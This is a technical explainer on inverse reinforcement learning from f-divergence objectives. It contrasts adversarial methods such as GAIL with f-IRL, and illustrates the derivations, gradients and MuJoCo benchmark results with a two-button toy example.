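# Inverse reinforcement learning from divergence objectives without min-max optimisation

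## Imitation as matching distributions, and how it became a two-player game

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain demonstrated behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that scores each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total score. Writing the reward function is often the hard part. Few people could specify considerate driving in code, though many could demonstrate it. A reward function learned from recordings of their driving could then be used to train a new controller, perhaps for a different car.

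Since 2016, many imitation methods have used a contest between two neural networks to make the learner's behaviour statistically indistinguishable from the expert's. A parallel line of work pursues the same goal without such a contest.

### States, policies and occupancy

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution of starting states, a reward $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The expert is the person or system that produced the demonstrations, and need not be perfect.

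A very small example shows most of the ideas. An agent makes a single decision by pressing one of two buttons. One always leads to outcome A and the other to outcome B, and then the episode ends. The expert chooses A 80% of the time, and the learner starts at 50%.

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it visits each state-action pair, with later steps discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

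The state marginal is the state-only version of the occupancy measure. In the A/B case, the occupancy measure is the pair of choice probabilities, (0.8, 0.2) for the expert and (0.5, 0.5) for the learner. Expected return is the sum of rewards weighted by occupancy. The basic reason for matching distributions is therefore that a learner with the expert's occupancy measure gets the expert's return under every reward function, including the unknown true one.

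An expert who picks A 80% of the time is awkward for ordinary reinforcement learning. If A is better, the optimal policy always picks A. The usual repair is an entropy bonus, a payment for keeping one's choices random. The policy that maximises reward plus this bonus is the soft-optimal policy. With the bonus at weight 1 it has the form

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a).$$

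Here $Q$ is the soft Q-function, the expected future reward plus entropy bonus after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V$ is the corresponding value of a state. In the A/B case, a reward that is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ higher for A than for B produces odds of four to one, exactly matching the expert's behaviour.

### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to imitate, ignores rewards. It treats the demonstrations as labelled data, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels, and fits a policy by supervised learning. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the usual loss as the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(a \mid s)]$.

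The policy is trained on states the expert visited, but when it runs, its own actions determine which states it reaches. A small deviation takes it to a slightly unfamiliar state, where it is less accurate, so it moves on to even less familiar states. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this problem covariate shift with compounding errors.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set out the classic bound for behavior cloning. Suppose the cloned policy disagrees with a deterministic expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $H$ steps along the expert's own path. The chance of at least one disagreement is then at most $H\varepsilon$. If one disagreement can lose the whole available reward $R$, the return gap (the expert's expected return minus the learner's) is at most about $RH\varepsilon$. When the maximum reward per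 step is 1, $R$ equals $H$ and the bound grows with the square of the horizon. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows a loss of 10 out of 100 points over 100 steps, but over 1,000 steps it allows a loss of all 1,000 points and so guarantees nothing.

That pessimism is partly an artefact of the analysis. Foster and colleagues proved that cloning with the log loss gives a gap that grows only linearly in $H$ if the expert is deterministic, the policy class contains the expert and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. For stochastic experts, the quadratic rate is unavoidable in general, but a condition close to "mistakes are recoverable" lowers the rate.

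The question is also unsettled in robotics. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, note that large-scale robot control now relies mainly on behavioural cloning, and reproduced some of its oddities in simulation. On two tasks with an unlimited stream of fresh demonstrations, policies that chose a new action at every step failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did far better. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that this is because they make fewer decisions and so have fewer chances to err. In smooth deterministic systems a cloned policy's error can grow like $2^H$, and committing to $k$ actions at a time lowers the bound to the order of $(k+1)^{H/k}$. A policy that still decides at every step, using an observation from several steps ago, gets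 exactly the same improvement, so errors do compound, but the number of decisions doesn't explain why.

### Learning a reward instead

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is the starting point for nearly everything that follows. It assumes that the expert is soft-optimal for some unknown reward and looks for that reward. Written for rewards (the original papers often use costs, which are rewards with the sign flipped), the objective is

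$$\min_r \Big[ \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + H(\pi) \Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r],$$

where the expectations are of discounted totals and $H(\pi)$ is the policy's discounted entropy. The bracket is the most that any policy could collect under $r$. The last term is what the expert collects. Minimising the difference therefore picks a reward under which hardly anything beats the expert.

In the A/B case the bracket has the closed form $\log(e^{r_A} + e^{r_B})$, so the objective is $\log(e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}) - 0.8\,r_A - 0.2\,r_B$. Setting its slope to zero gives $r_A - r_B = \ln 4$, the gap found above. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes the same problem as maximum likelihood, which here means choosing the reward whose soft-optimal behaviour makes the demonstrations most probable.

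Only the gap is pinned down. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, and in problems with more than one step there is a much larger freedom called potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, the potential, set to zero at terminal states, and replace the reward by

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Shaping adds a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Over a whole trajectory everything cancels except the potential of the first state, so every policy starting from $s$ loses the same amount $\Phi(s)$, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of policies. It also preserves the soft-optimal policy, because it lowers the soft Q-function by $\Phi(s)$ for every action and the term cancels in the formula for $\pi$. Skalse,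 Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, conclude more generally that when two rewards induce the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them.

This would be harmless if the world never changed. Suppose that in a two-step version of the example the true reward is 1.39 for leaving A and zero otherwise. Ignoring discounting, shaping the reward with a potential of 1.39 at A moves the 1.39 to the earlier press of the left button, which leads to A. Both rewards explain the expert equally well. If the wires are then swapped so that the left button leads to B, the right button is better under the true reward, but the left button is still better under the shaped reward, because that reward is recorded against the buttons.

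### Measuring how far apart two behaviours are

Older algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning had a practical problem as well. Each trial reward required solving a full reinforcement learning problem to see what the best policy would do. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone who only wants the behaviour should pay for the reward. They proved that recovering a cost with a convex penalty $\psi$ on the cost function, and then running reinforcement learning on it, gives the same policy as solving

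$$\min_\pi \; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E),$$

where $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure and $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of the penalty, which here works as a measure of distance. In other words the detour through a cost was occupancy matching all along, and the costs played the part of Lagrange multipliers, the prices attached to each mismatch. With no penalty the match has to be exact. That is useless with a finite set of demonstrations, because the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair that happens to be missing from the data. A softer distance is needed.

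The f-divergences are the usual supply. Write $p$ for the expert's distribution, $q$ for the learner's and $u = p/q$ for the density ratio. Any convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$ then defines

$$D_f(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right).$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions agree, and $f$ determines how much each kind of disagreement counts. The last column below gives the divergence in the A/B case, with the expert at 80% and the learner at 50%.

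| Divergence | Generator $f(u)$ | Written out | A/B value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $u \log u$ | $\sum p \log (p/q)$ | 0.19 |
| Reverse KL | $-\log u$ | $\sum q \log (q/p)$ | 0.22 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\tfrac12\big[u \log u - (u+1)\log\tfrac{u+1}{2}\big]$ | $\tfrac12 \sum \big[p \log \tfrac{2p}{p+q} + q \log \tfrac{2q}{p+q}\big]$ | 0.05 |
| Chi-squared | $(u-1)^2$ | $\sum (p-q)^2/q$ | 0.36 |

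For instance, the forward KL value is $0.8 \ln 1.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.19$. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) gives a longer list of this kind, with two errors. Its Jensen-Shannon generator lacks the factor of one half that appears in the integral, and its chi-squared integral has $p$ in the denominator where the generator gives $q$.

The choice of $f$ affects the answer only when the learner can't match the expert perfectly. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, imagine a racing driver who steers sometimes left and sometimes right of an obstacle, and a learner restricted to a single bell curve of steering angles. Forward KL imposes an unlimited penalty for missing anything the expert does, so the best bell curve covers both routes, and its most likely steering angle leads into the obstacle. Reverse KL penalises doing what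 the expert never does, so the learner settles on one side. They confirmed the pattern by exact enumeration in a three-action toy problem, where Jensen-Shannon behaved like forward KL.

Behavioural cloning also belongs to this family. The probability of a trajectory is a product of policy terms and environment terms. The environment terms are the same for expert and learner, so they cancel in the ratio of their trajectory probabilities. As Ke and colleagues observe, this makes the forward KL between trajectory distributions equal to the cloning loss plus a constant, which is why cloning doesn't need to run the learner. Most divergences between occupancy measures allow no such cancellation, and estimating them normally requires samples of the learner's behaviour.

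### From a divergence to a contest

The formula for $D_f$ needs the density ratio, and nobody has it. There are only samples: recorded steps from the expert and fresh steps from the learner. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, used a way round this that rests on a standard fact about convex functions. Such a function equals the upper envelope of its tangent lines:

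$$f(u) = \sup_t \{\, t u - f^*(t) \,\}, \qquad f^*(t) = \sup_u \{\, u t - f(u) \,\}.$$

Substitute this into the definition of $D_f$. The factor $q$ cancels the denominator of the ratio, and choosing a value of $t$ for each $x$ amounts to choosing a function $T(x)$, known as a test function. The result is

$$D_f(p \,\|\, q) \;\ge\; \sup_T \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[T(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[f^*(T(x))].$$

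Both terms are plain averages over samples. The two sides are equal when the class of test functions includes $T(x) = f'(p(x)/q(x))$.

For forward KL, $f'(u) = 1 + \log u$ and $f^*(t) = e^{t-1}$. In the A/B case, the best test function is 1.47 at A and 0.08 at B. The expert's average of $T$ is 1.19 and the learner's average of $f^*(T)$ is 1, so the difference is the same 0.19 as before. A poor test function, such as $T = 1$ everywhere, gives zero, which underestimates the divergence.

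The contest comes in at the next step. The aim is to make the divergence small by changing the policy, yet the divergence is itself now a maximum over test functions:

$$\min_\pi \max_T \; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[T(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[f^*(T(s,a))].$$

Nowozin and colleagues used this form to train image generators, and Ke and colleagues applied it to imitation. The solution is a saddle point, a minimum in one direction and a maximum in the other.

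When $T$ is fixed, the learner solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $f^*(T)$. At the best $T$, this reward equals $u f'(u) - f(u)$. Up to constants and scale, that is $u$ for forward KL, $\log u$ for reverse KL, $\log(1+u)$ for Jensen-Shannon and $u^2$ for chi-squared. All four increase with $u$, so each rewards the learner for going where the expert goes more often than the learner does.

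### GAIL

Ho and Ermon's algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning or GAIL, is the Jensen-Shannon case. A neural network called the discriminator takes the part of the test function, and its job is the familiar one of classifying state-action pairs as the expert's or the learner's. Training repeats a short loop:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Take a gradient step that improves the discriminator at separating the learner's pairs from the expert's.
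3. Take a policy step with the discriminator's output as the reward signal, using TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that limits how far the policy can move at once.

In Ho and Ermon's paper, a high output $D$ means "learner", and the policy minimises $\log D$. Most later papers use the opposite labels, as do the numbers below. With these labels, the ideal discriminator is $D = p/(p+q)$, the density ratio is $u = D/(1-D)$, and the learner's reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which equals $\log(1+u)$.

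GAIL worked well with few demonstrations. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks. On the five that involve walking or running, it almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance, regardless of dataset size. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size tested, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, a simple reaching arm. However, GAIL needed about as much interaction with the simulator as training the expert on the true reward.

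The two-player game produces a policy. Fu and colleagues point out that the discriminator can't then be used as a reward, because at the optimum it outputs one half for every state and action. The A/B case illustrates this.

| | A, at the start | B, at the start | A, at a match | B, at a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's probability | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Learner's probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
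| Density ratio $u$ | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Discriminator $D$ | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Forward KL test function | 1.47 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |
| GAIL's reward $\log(1+u)$ | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

At the start, every signal is higher for A. Once the learner matches the expert, the divergence is zero and every signal is flat. A fresh learner trained on the final reward with an entropy bonus would end up back at 50%, whereas a reward gap of 1.39 would have taken it to 80%. Real discriminators stop short of the optimum and keep some slope, but the objective doesn't ensure that this slope reflects the expert's goals.

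### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Critics often blame the problems of GAIL and related methods on "adversarial training". The term covers three features that can occur separately: a saddle-point objective, alternating updates, and a reward that becomes outdated as the policy changes.

Having a saddle point is a mathematical property of an objective, and it makes convergence harder to guarantee. The proof that Nowozin and colleagues give for their simplest algorithm holds only near a saddle point where the objective curves strongly upwards in one set of parameters and strongly downwards in the other. But maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is also a min-max problem, and in the A/B case a closed form for the inner maximum removed the difficulty, leaving an ordinary minimisation over a single number. Whether there is a two-player game therefore depends partly on how much of the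 problem can be solved exactly.

Alternating updates to a discriminator and a policy are little evidence that a method is a two-player game, because many ordinary minimisation algorithms also update one block of parameters and then another, with both steps serving the same objective. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) alternates between policy and reward updates and trains a discriminator along the way, but it still ends with a reward that can be kept.

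The expiring reward seems to cause the most harm. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, stress that the discriminator's signal is specific to the current policy and soon becomes invalid if the policy changes too greedily. In the A/B case without an entropy bonus, the reward $\log u$ starts at 0.47 for A and −0.92 for B, so a learner that optimises it fully chooses A every time. The ratio $u$ is then 0.8 at A and infinite at B, so the next full optimisation makes the learner choose B every time. Small steps avoid this swing. GAIL takes them through TRPO, though Ho and Ermon's stated reason is noise in the estimated policy gradient. Ni and colleagues call a reward that expires like this non-stationary. A stationary reward is one on which a policy trained from scratch to convergence matches the expert.

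Non-adversarial methods have not made adversarial imitation obsolete. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that adversarial imitation has a reputation for instability, but describe the record of non-adversarial methods as mixed. They kept the min-max structure and changed only the function that turns density ratios into rewards. A language model proposed candidate functions, and they kept those whose trained policies ended closest to the expert. The function they found beat GAIL and several variants on tasks outside the search. At least some of the instability therefore came from the shape of the reward, since a better function reduced it without removing the min-max structure.

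## f-IRL: following the gradient of a divergence to a reward

GAIL changes the policy to reduce a divergence, and the reward it uses during training becomes flat by the end. f-IRL, which Ni and colleagues presented at the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning, changes the reward instead. Each reward function has a soft-optimal policy, which visits each state with a fixed frequency. The divergence between these frequencies and the expert's is therefore a function of the reward alone. Its gradient gives the direction in which to change the reward, and the objective needs no test function or second player.

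f-IRL compares state marginals and learns a reward $r_\theta(s)$ that depends only on the state, where $\theta$ stands for the weights of a neural network. The demonstrations can therefore be bare recordings of states, such as the positions and speeds of a walking robot's joints, without the motor commands. Episodes have a fixed length $T$ and there is no discounting, so the state marginal is just the share of steps spent in each state.

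### Deriving the gradient

Write $\tau$ for a trajectory and $P(\tau)$ for the environment's contribution to its probability, meaning the chance of the starting state times the chance of each transition. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the derivation assumes that the soft-optimal policy produces trajectories with probability

$$\rho_\theta(\tau) = \frac{P(\tau)\, e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{Z_\theta}, \qquad R_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_\theta(s_t), \qquad Z_\theta = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\, e^{R_\theta(\tau)}.$$

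One more unit of total reward makes a trajectory $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. (This is exact only in a deterministic environment, a restriction that gets its own discussion below.)

Let $n_\tau(s)$ be the number of times a trajectory visits state $s$. Averaging over trajectories gives the learner's state marginal:

$$\rho_\theta(s) = \frac{1}{T} \cdot \frac{\sum_\tau P(\tau)\, e^{R_\theta(\tau)}\, n_\tau(s)}{Z_\theta}.$$

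The reward parameters appear above and below the line, so the derivative needs the quotient rule. Differentiating $e^{R_\theta(\tau)}$ multiplies it by $G_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)$, the reward gradients added up along the trajectory. The numerator contributes the first term below and $Z_\theta$ the second:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho_\theta(s) = \frac{1}{T}\Big( \mathbb{E}[n_\tau(s)\, G_\theta(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}[n_\tau(s)]\; \mathbb{E}[G_\theta(\tau)] \Big) = \frac{1}{T}\, \mathrm{Cov}_\tau\big(n_\tau(s),\, G_\theta(\tau)\big).$$

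So a higher reward at one state brings more visits to every state that tends to lie on the same trajectories.

What remains is the chain rule. Each state adds $q f(p/q)$ to the divergence, and only the learner's frequency $q$ depends on the reward. The derivative of that term with respect to $q$ is

$$h_f(u) = f(u) - f'(u)\,u, \qquad u = p/q.$$

Multiply this by the change in each state's frequency and add over states. Counting $h_f$ once per visit is the same as adding it up along the trajectory, so the result is

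$$\nabla_\theta D_f = \frac{1}{T}\, \mathrm{Cov}_\tau\Big( \sum_{t} h_f\big(u(s_t)\big),\; \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t) \Big).$$

This is the central theorem of Ni and colleagues, who also divide by the weight of the entropy bonus when it isn't 1. Everything in it except the density ratio $u$ comes from the learner's own trajectories.

The adversarial learner's reward at the best test function is $u f'(u) - f(u)$, which equals $-h_f(u)$, so adversarial methods and f-IRL get the same signal from the density ratio. An adversarial method uses this signal directly as the policy's reward, so the reward changes whenever the policy does. f-IRL instead uses it to update a separate reward function, where the corrections accumulate.

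### The gradient in the A/B case

With one decision per episode, the gradient with respect to A's reward is $q_A q_B \,(h_f(u_A) - h_f(u_B))$. The learner initially chooses A and B with equal probability, so $q_A q_B = 0.25$, and the density ratios are $u_A = 1.6$ and $u_B = 0.4$.

| Divergence | $h_f(u)$ | At A | At B | Gradient for A's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $-u$ | −1.60 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
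| Reverse KL | $1 - \log u$ | 0.53 | 1.92 | −0.35 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\log 2 - \log(1+u)$ | −0.26 | 0.36 | −0.15 |

The Jensen-Shannon row omits the factor of one half from the generator, as Ni and colleagues do; with it, the gradient would be −0.08. The additive constants do not change the covariance, so they do not affect the gradient. All three gradients are negative, so gradient descent raises A's reward and lowers B's by the same amount.

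The forward-KL value is also 0.5 − 0.8, the learner's frequency of A minus the expert's. In a one-step problem, it equals this difference at every policy, because weighting the learner's visits by $u$ turns them into the expert's visits. The difference is also the slope of the maximum-entropy objective, so the two methods are identical here.

With equal initial rewards and a step size of 1, the first forward-KL step creates a gap of 0.6 between the two rewards, and the learner's soft-optimal policy then chooses A 65% of the time. After three steps the gap is 1.08 and the learner chooses A 75% of the time. The gap converges to $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and the learner's probability of choosing A to 80%. The density ratios are then 1, as in GAIL, and the gradient is zero, but the gap between the rewards remains.

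### Credit for whole trajectories

In longer episodes, maximum-entropy IRL and the forward-KL version of f-IRL update the reward differently. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the gradient of the maximum-entropy objective as the learner's expected sum of reward gradients minus the expert's. When the reward has a separate value for each state, this gradient compares the learner's and expert's expected visit counts one state at a time. The forward-KL version of f-IRL compares trajectories, and raises the reward of every state on a trajectory whose average density ratio is high, including states the learner already visits often enough.

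Suppose an agent has three two-step routes: A then C, B then C, and B then D. The learner takes each a third of the time. The expert takes A then C a third of the time and B then D the rest. The learner and the expert visit A equally often, so maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning does not change A's reward. It lowers C's reward because the learner visits C more often than the expert does. f-IRL also lowers C's reward. Because the only route through A leads to C, it lowers A's reward too, by half as much. Both methods' updates reduce the mismatch, and both become zero when the state marginals agree.

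Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, argue for a stronger connection, in which the forward-KL gradient of f-IRL with a state-only reward is always proportional to the maximum-entropy gradient, which is the gradient of the demonstrations' likelihood. One line of their proof replaces an average of covariances within single trajectories with the covariance over all visited states. The two are equal only in special cases, and in the three-route example the gradients point in different directions. The claim holds for one-step episodes, but for longer ones f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL are better thought of as closely related methods with the same target.

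### The algorithm

f-IRL takes as input either recordings of expert states or a formula for the expert's state density. With recordings, one round goes as follows:

1. Train a policy on the current reward with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and record its trajectories. Ni and colleagues use soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains a policy and a soft Q-function together.
2. Train a classifier to tell the expert's states from the learner's, and read the density ratio $u(s)$ from its output.
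3. Compute $h_f(u)$ at every recorded state, add it up along each trajectory, and estimate its covariance with the summed reward gradients.
4. Move the reward parameters a small step against the gradient, and start again.

Step 2 resembles GAIL and has the same loss function, but it uses the classifier's output differently. GAIL gives the output to the policy as reward, which makes the classifier a player in the min-max game. f-IRL uses the classifier only to estimate $u$, one quantity in a formula. Any other estimate of $u$ would work equally well, and in the A/B case counting button presses would be enough. After training, we can discard the classifier and keep the reward network.

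f-IRL is still a bilevel problem, with one optimisation nested inside another. The inner one finds the policy that maximises a given reward plus entropy, and the outer one adjusts the reward to minimise a divergence that depends on that policy. Neither objective is the negative of the other, so the solution isn't a saddle point.

The outer problem is still difficult without the saddle point. Even in the A/B case, the reverse KL is not convex in the reward gap. It flattens out when the gap is very large in either direction, so a learner that starts with a gap far from the right one gets only a small gradient. Gradient descent on a neural-network reward is not guaranteed to find the best one.

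Step 1 takes more computation. The gradient formula holds for the soft-optimal policy of the current reward, so strictly speaking every small change in reward requires another complete run of reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon developed GAIL in response to this same problem in older inverse reinforcement learning. Continuing from the previous policy saves much of the work, since a small change in reward calls for a small change in behaviour. But if the policy has had too little training, it isn't the one the formula assumes, and the covariance computed from its trajectories only approximates the slope of the divergence. On their own set of tasks, Chen and colleagues measured 3 to 14 seconds per iteration for GAIL and 16 to 85 seconds for f-IRL. The amount of work in an iteration differs between the two methods, so the ratio is only a rough guide to total computing time.

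### When the environment involves chance

The derivation started from trajectories with probability proportional to $P(\tau)\,e^{R_\theta(\tau)}$. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) works through the conditions under which this describes a soft-optimal agent. If every action has a single possible result, it does. If the environment is random, the formula corresponds to a different recursion for the soft Q-function:

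$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{V(s')}\big] \quad \text{in place of} \quad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

The exponential lets one very good outcome outweigh several bad ones. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe button worth 1 and a gamble that pays 3 or −3 on a fair coin toss. The gamble is worth 0 on average, so a soft-optimal agent chooses it 27% of the time. Under the product formula, the agent chooses it 79% of the time and wins more than 99% of those gambles, as though it could influence the coin. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this optimism as an artefact of exact inference in the model, not a useful property.

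In f-IRL, the recorded trajectories follow the true dynamics, because soft actor-critic learns from the real environment with a real coin. The error is in the derivative. If the reward for winning rises slightly, the soft-optimal agent that gambles 27% of the time can win more often only by gambling more often. Wins and losses therefore both become more frequent, each at a rate of 0.05 per unit of reward. The covariance formula gives 0.12 for wins and −0.02 for losses, so it more than doubles the first effect and gets the sign of the second wrong.

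This does limited damage, because a perfect match is still a fixed point. When the learner's state marginal equals the expert's, $u$ is 1 everywhere, so every trajectory has the same total of $h_f$ and the covariance is zero whatever the dynamics. The updates are still affected before a match is reached. There is also a problem when no reward the network can represent gives a perfect match, since the process can then settle on a reward that doesn't minimise the divergence.

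Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem. As *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, it uses the ordinary expectation over next states, and the version with the product formula is its special case for deterministic environments. Its gradient, learner minus expert, is correct with random transitions too. For a task with a lot of chance in it, such as driving among other people, that's a point in favour of the older method. Simulated robots are a mild case, because the physics is deterministic and only the starting position varies a little. (Random starting states also break the formula, which treats a lucky start as something the agent can choose.)

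### Borrowing the expert's trajectories

A second departure from the theorem is deliberate. Suppose the learner in the A/B case has drifted to choosing A only 1% of the time. The reverse-KL gradient for A's reward is then −0.06, much weaker than the −0.35 at the start, although the learner is now much further from the expert. The Jensen-Shannon gradient also weakens. The forward-KL gradient remains strong, at −0.79, but estimating it depends on rare visits to A. A batch of 50 episodes has a 60% chance of containing none, in which case the estimated covariance is exactly zero. In a robot's high-dimensional state space, a beginner's trajectories may hardly overlap with the expert's.

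Ni and colleagues respond by computing the covariance over a mixture of the learner's and the expert's trajectories. In the 1% case, an equal mixture makes the reverse-KL gradient 24 times as large, changing it from −0.06 to −1.44, but the result is no longer the slope of the divergence. At the original 50% policy, the same mixture gives −0.32, which is slightly too small in magnitude. In a one-step problem, the mixture changes only the gradient's size, but in longer episodes it can also change the direction.

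The bias disappears when the learner's trajectories have the same distribution as the expert's, because mixing then changes nothing. As with random dynamics, this argument requires that the learner can match the expert's distribution. It usually can't with one short demonstration and a limited network, so the practical algorithm follows the derived gradient only approximately and may stop at a slightly different point. Mixing also requires complete expert trajectories, because the covariance uses sums over an episode. If the expert data is a shuffled collection of states, or a density without trajectories, only the unmixed version works.

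### Tests on simulated robots

The main experiments use four locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator and standard test bed for this kind of research: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a running "half-cheetah" and a four-legged ant. Ni and colleagues gave each method 1, 4 or 16 expert trajectories, repeated each experiment with three random seeds, and scored the learned policies by their return under the true reward, as a fraction of the expert's. f-IRL did better than the adversarial methods they tested, with fewer demonstrations and less interaction with the simulator.

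Plain maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning came close to f-IRL in the same comparison. Both methods train a soft-optimal policy, compare its states with the expert's and take a small step on a reward that they keep, but they weight the trajectories differently when computing the step. This suggests that much of the advantage over adversarial methods came from the shared loop and not from the choice of f-divergence. With three seeds, small differences between f-IRL and the older method, or among f-IRL's three divergences, don't mean much. The scores also seem to depend on the set-up, since Chen and colleagues got far weaker ones when they reran f-IRL.

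The most important test of the learned reward is whether it can train a new policy. Ni and colleagues froze the reward, discarded the policy trained alongside it, and trained new policies from scratch. These reached between 0.82 and 1.02 times the expert's return, depending on the task. This is direct evidence that the reward is stationary, because a reward that worked only as a changing signal for one particular learner, as GAIL's does, should have trained a randomly initialised policy badly.

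The return of 0.82 on the worst task also means some performance was lost, but the experiment doesn't show whether the reward or the second round of reinforcement learning caused the loss. The retrained policies had the same body and physics as the originals, so the test can't establish whether the reward captures the expert's goal. Ni and colleagues also tried transferring a reward to an ant with disabled legs, which is a harder test of that question.

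### Writing the target by hand

The gradient depends on the expert only through its state density, so a designer can specify that density directly, without an expert. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach et al., 2019) had already treated exploration as matching a given distribution over states, usually a uniform one, with prior knowledge built in where available. f-IRL, which Lee and Eysenbach also co-wrote, adds a way to turn such a target into a reward function that can still be used after training.

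With no expert samples to train a classifier on, the algorithm instead fits a density model to the learner's states and divides the target density by it. The rest of the procedure is unchanged. Density models work well only in a few dimensions, so this is practical for something like the position of a robot's hand but much less so for a full set of joint angles and speeds. Ni and colleagues used a simulated arm, with target densities for its fingertip position that had one or two peaks.

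Relative weights, say 4 for A and 1 for B, are much easier to write than a proper density, which has to sum to 1 over all states. The reverse KL can use these weights without normalisation. Multiplying the target by a constant $c$ changes $h_f = 1 - \log u$ by $-\log c$ at every step. Over an episode of fixed length, this adds the same amount to every trajectory, so the covariance doesn't change. With weights of 4 and 1 in the A/B case, the gradient is still −0.35.

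The forward KL is nearly as tolerant of wrong scaling. Its $h_f$ is proportional to $u$, so the constant multiplies the whole gradient and acts like a different step size. Jensen-Shannon is less tolerant because $\log(1 + cu)$ changes shape with $c$, so wrong scaling would move where the reward settles.

Under the reverse KL, a relative weight of zero makes $-\log u$ infinite wherever the learner enters the forbidden region, so a usable target must give every reachable state a small positive weight. A hand-written target may also be physically impossible to match. For example, an agent can't achieve a uniform density over a building if it must repeatedly pass through the corridor to visit all the rooms. No reward can then bring the divergence to zero, and the choice of divergence determines which compromise the agent makes, as it did for the racing driver and the obstacle.

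### What later work kept

f-IRL was the first in this group of methods to give an explicit gradient from an f-divergence to a reward network. Chen and colleagues class it, together with the later ML-IRL, as a non-adversarial method with an explicit reward, meaning that a separate model outputs the reward. They see the advantage of that design in changed environments, where a reward stored inside a Q-function is mixed up with the old dynamics.

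*Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) minimises an f-divergence between state marginals directly, without learning a reward. It applies this to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and treats the partly denoised images as states. A learned reward could be used to train another model, but there is little reason to learn one if the only goal is a better sampler for one model.

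The original f-IRL algorithm is still used as a baseline. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran it on five MuJoCo tasks with five seeds each, adding the environment's reward to the learned one. On a swimming task, its average return was 329, compared with 78 for soft actor-critic using the environment's reward alone and 360 for the expert. On the two-legged walker, f-IRL had the highest average of the seven methods, though the spread between seeds was larger than its lead. On the ant, it came fifth, with 3,454 compared with 4,816 for the best method. Because every method also received the true reward, these results measure how much demonstrations help when that reward is available. They can't show how well f-IRL imitates without it.

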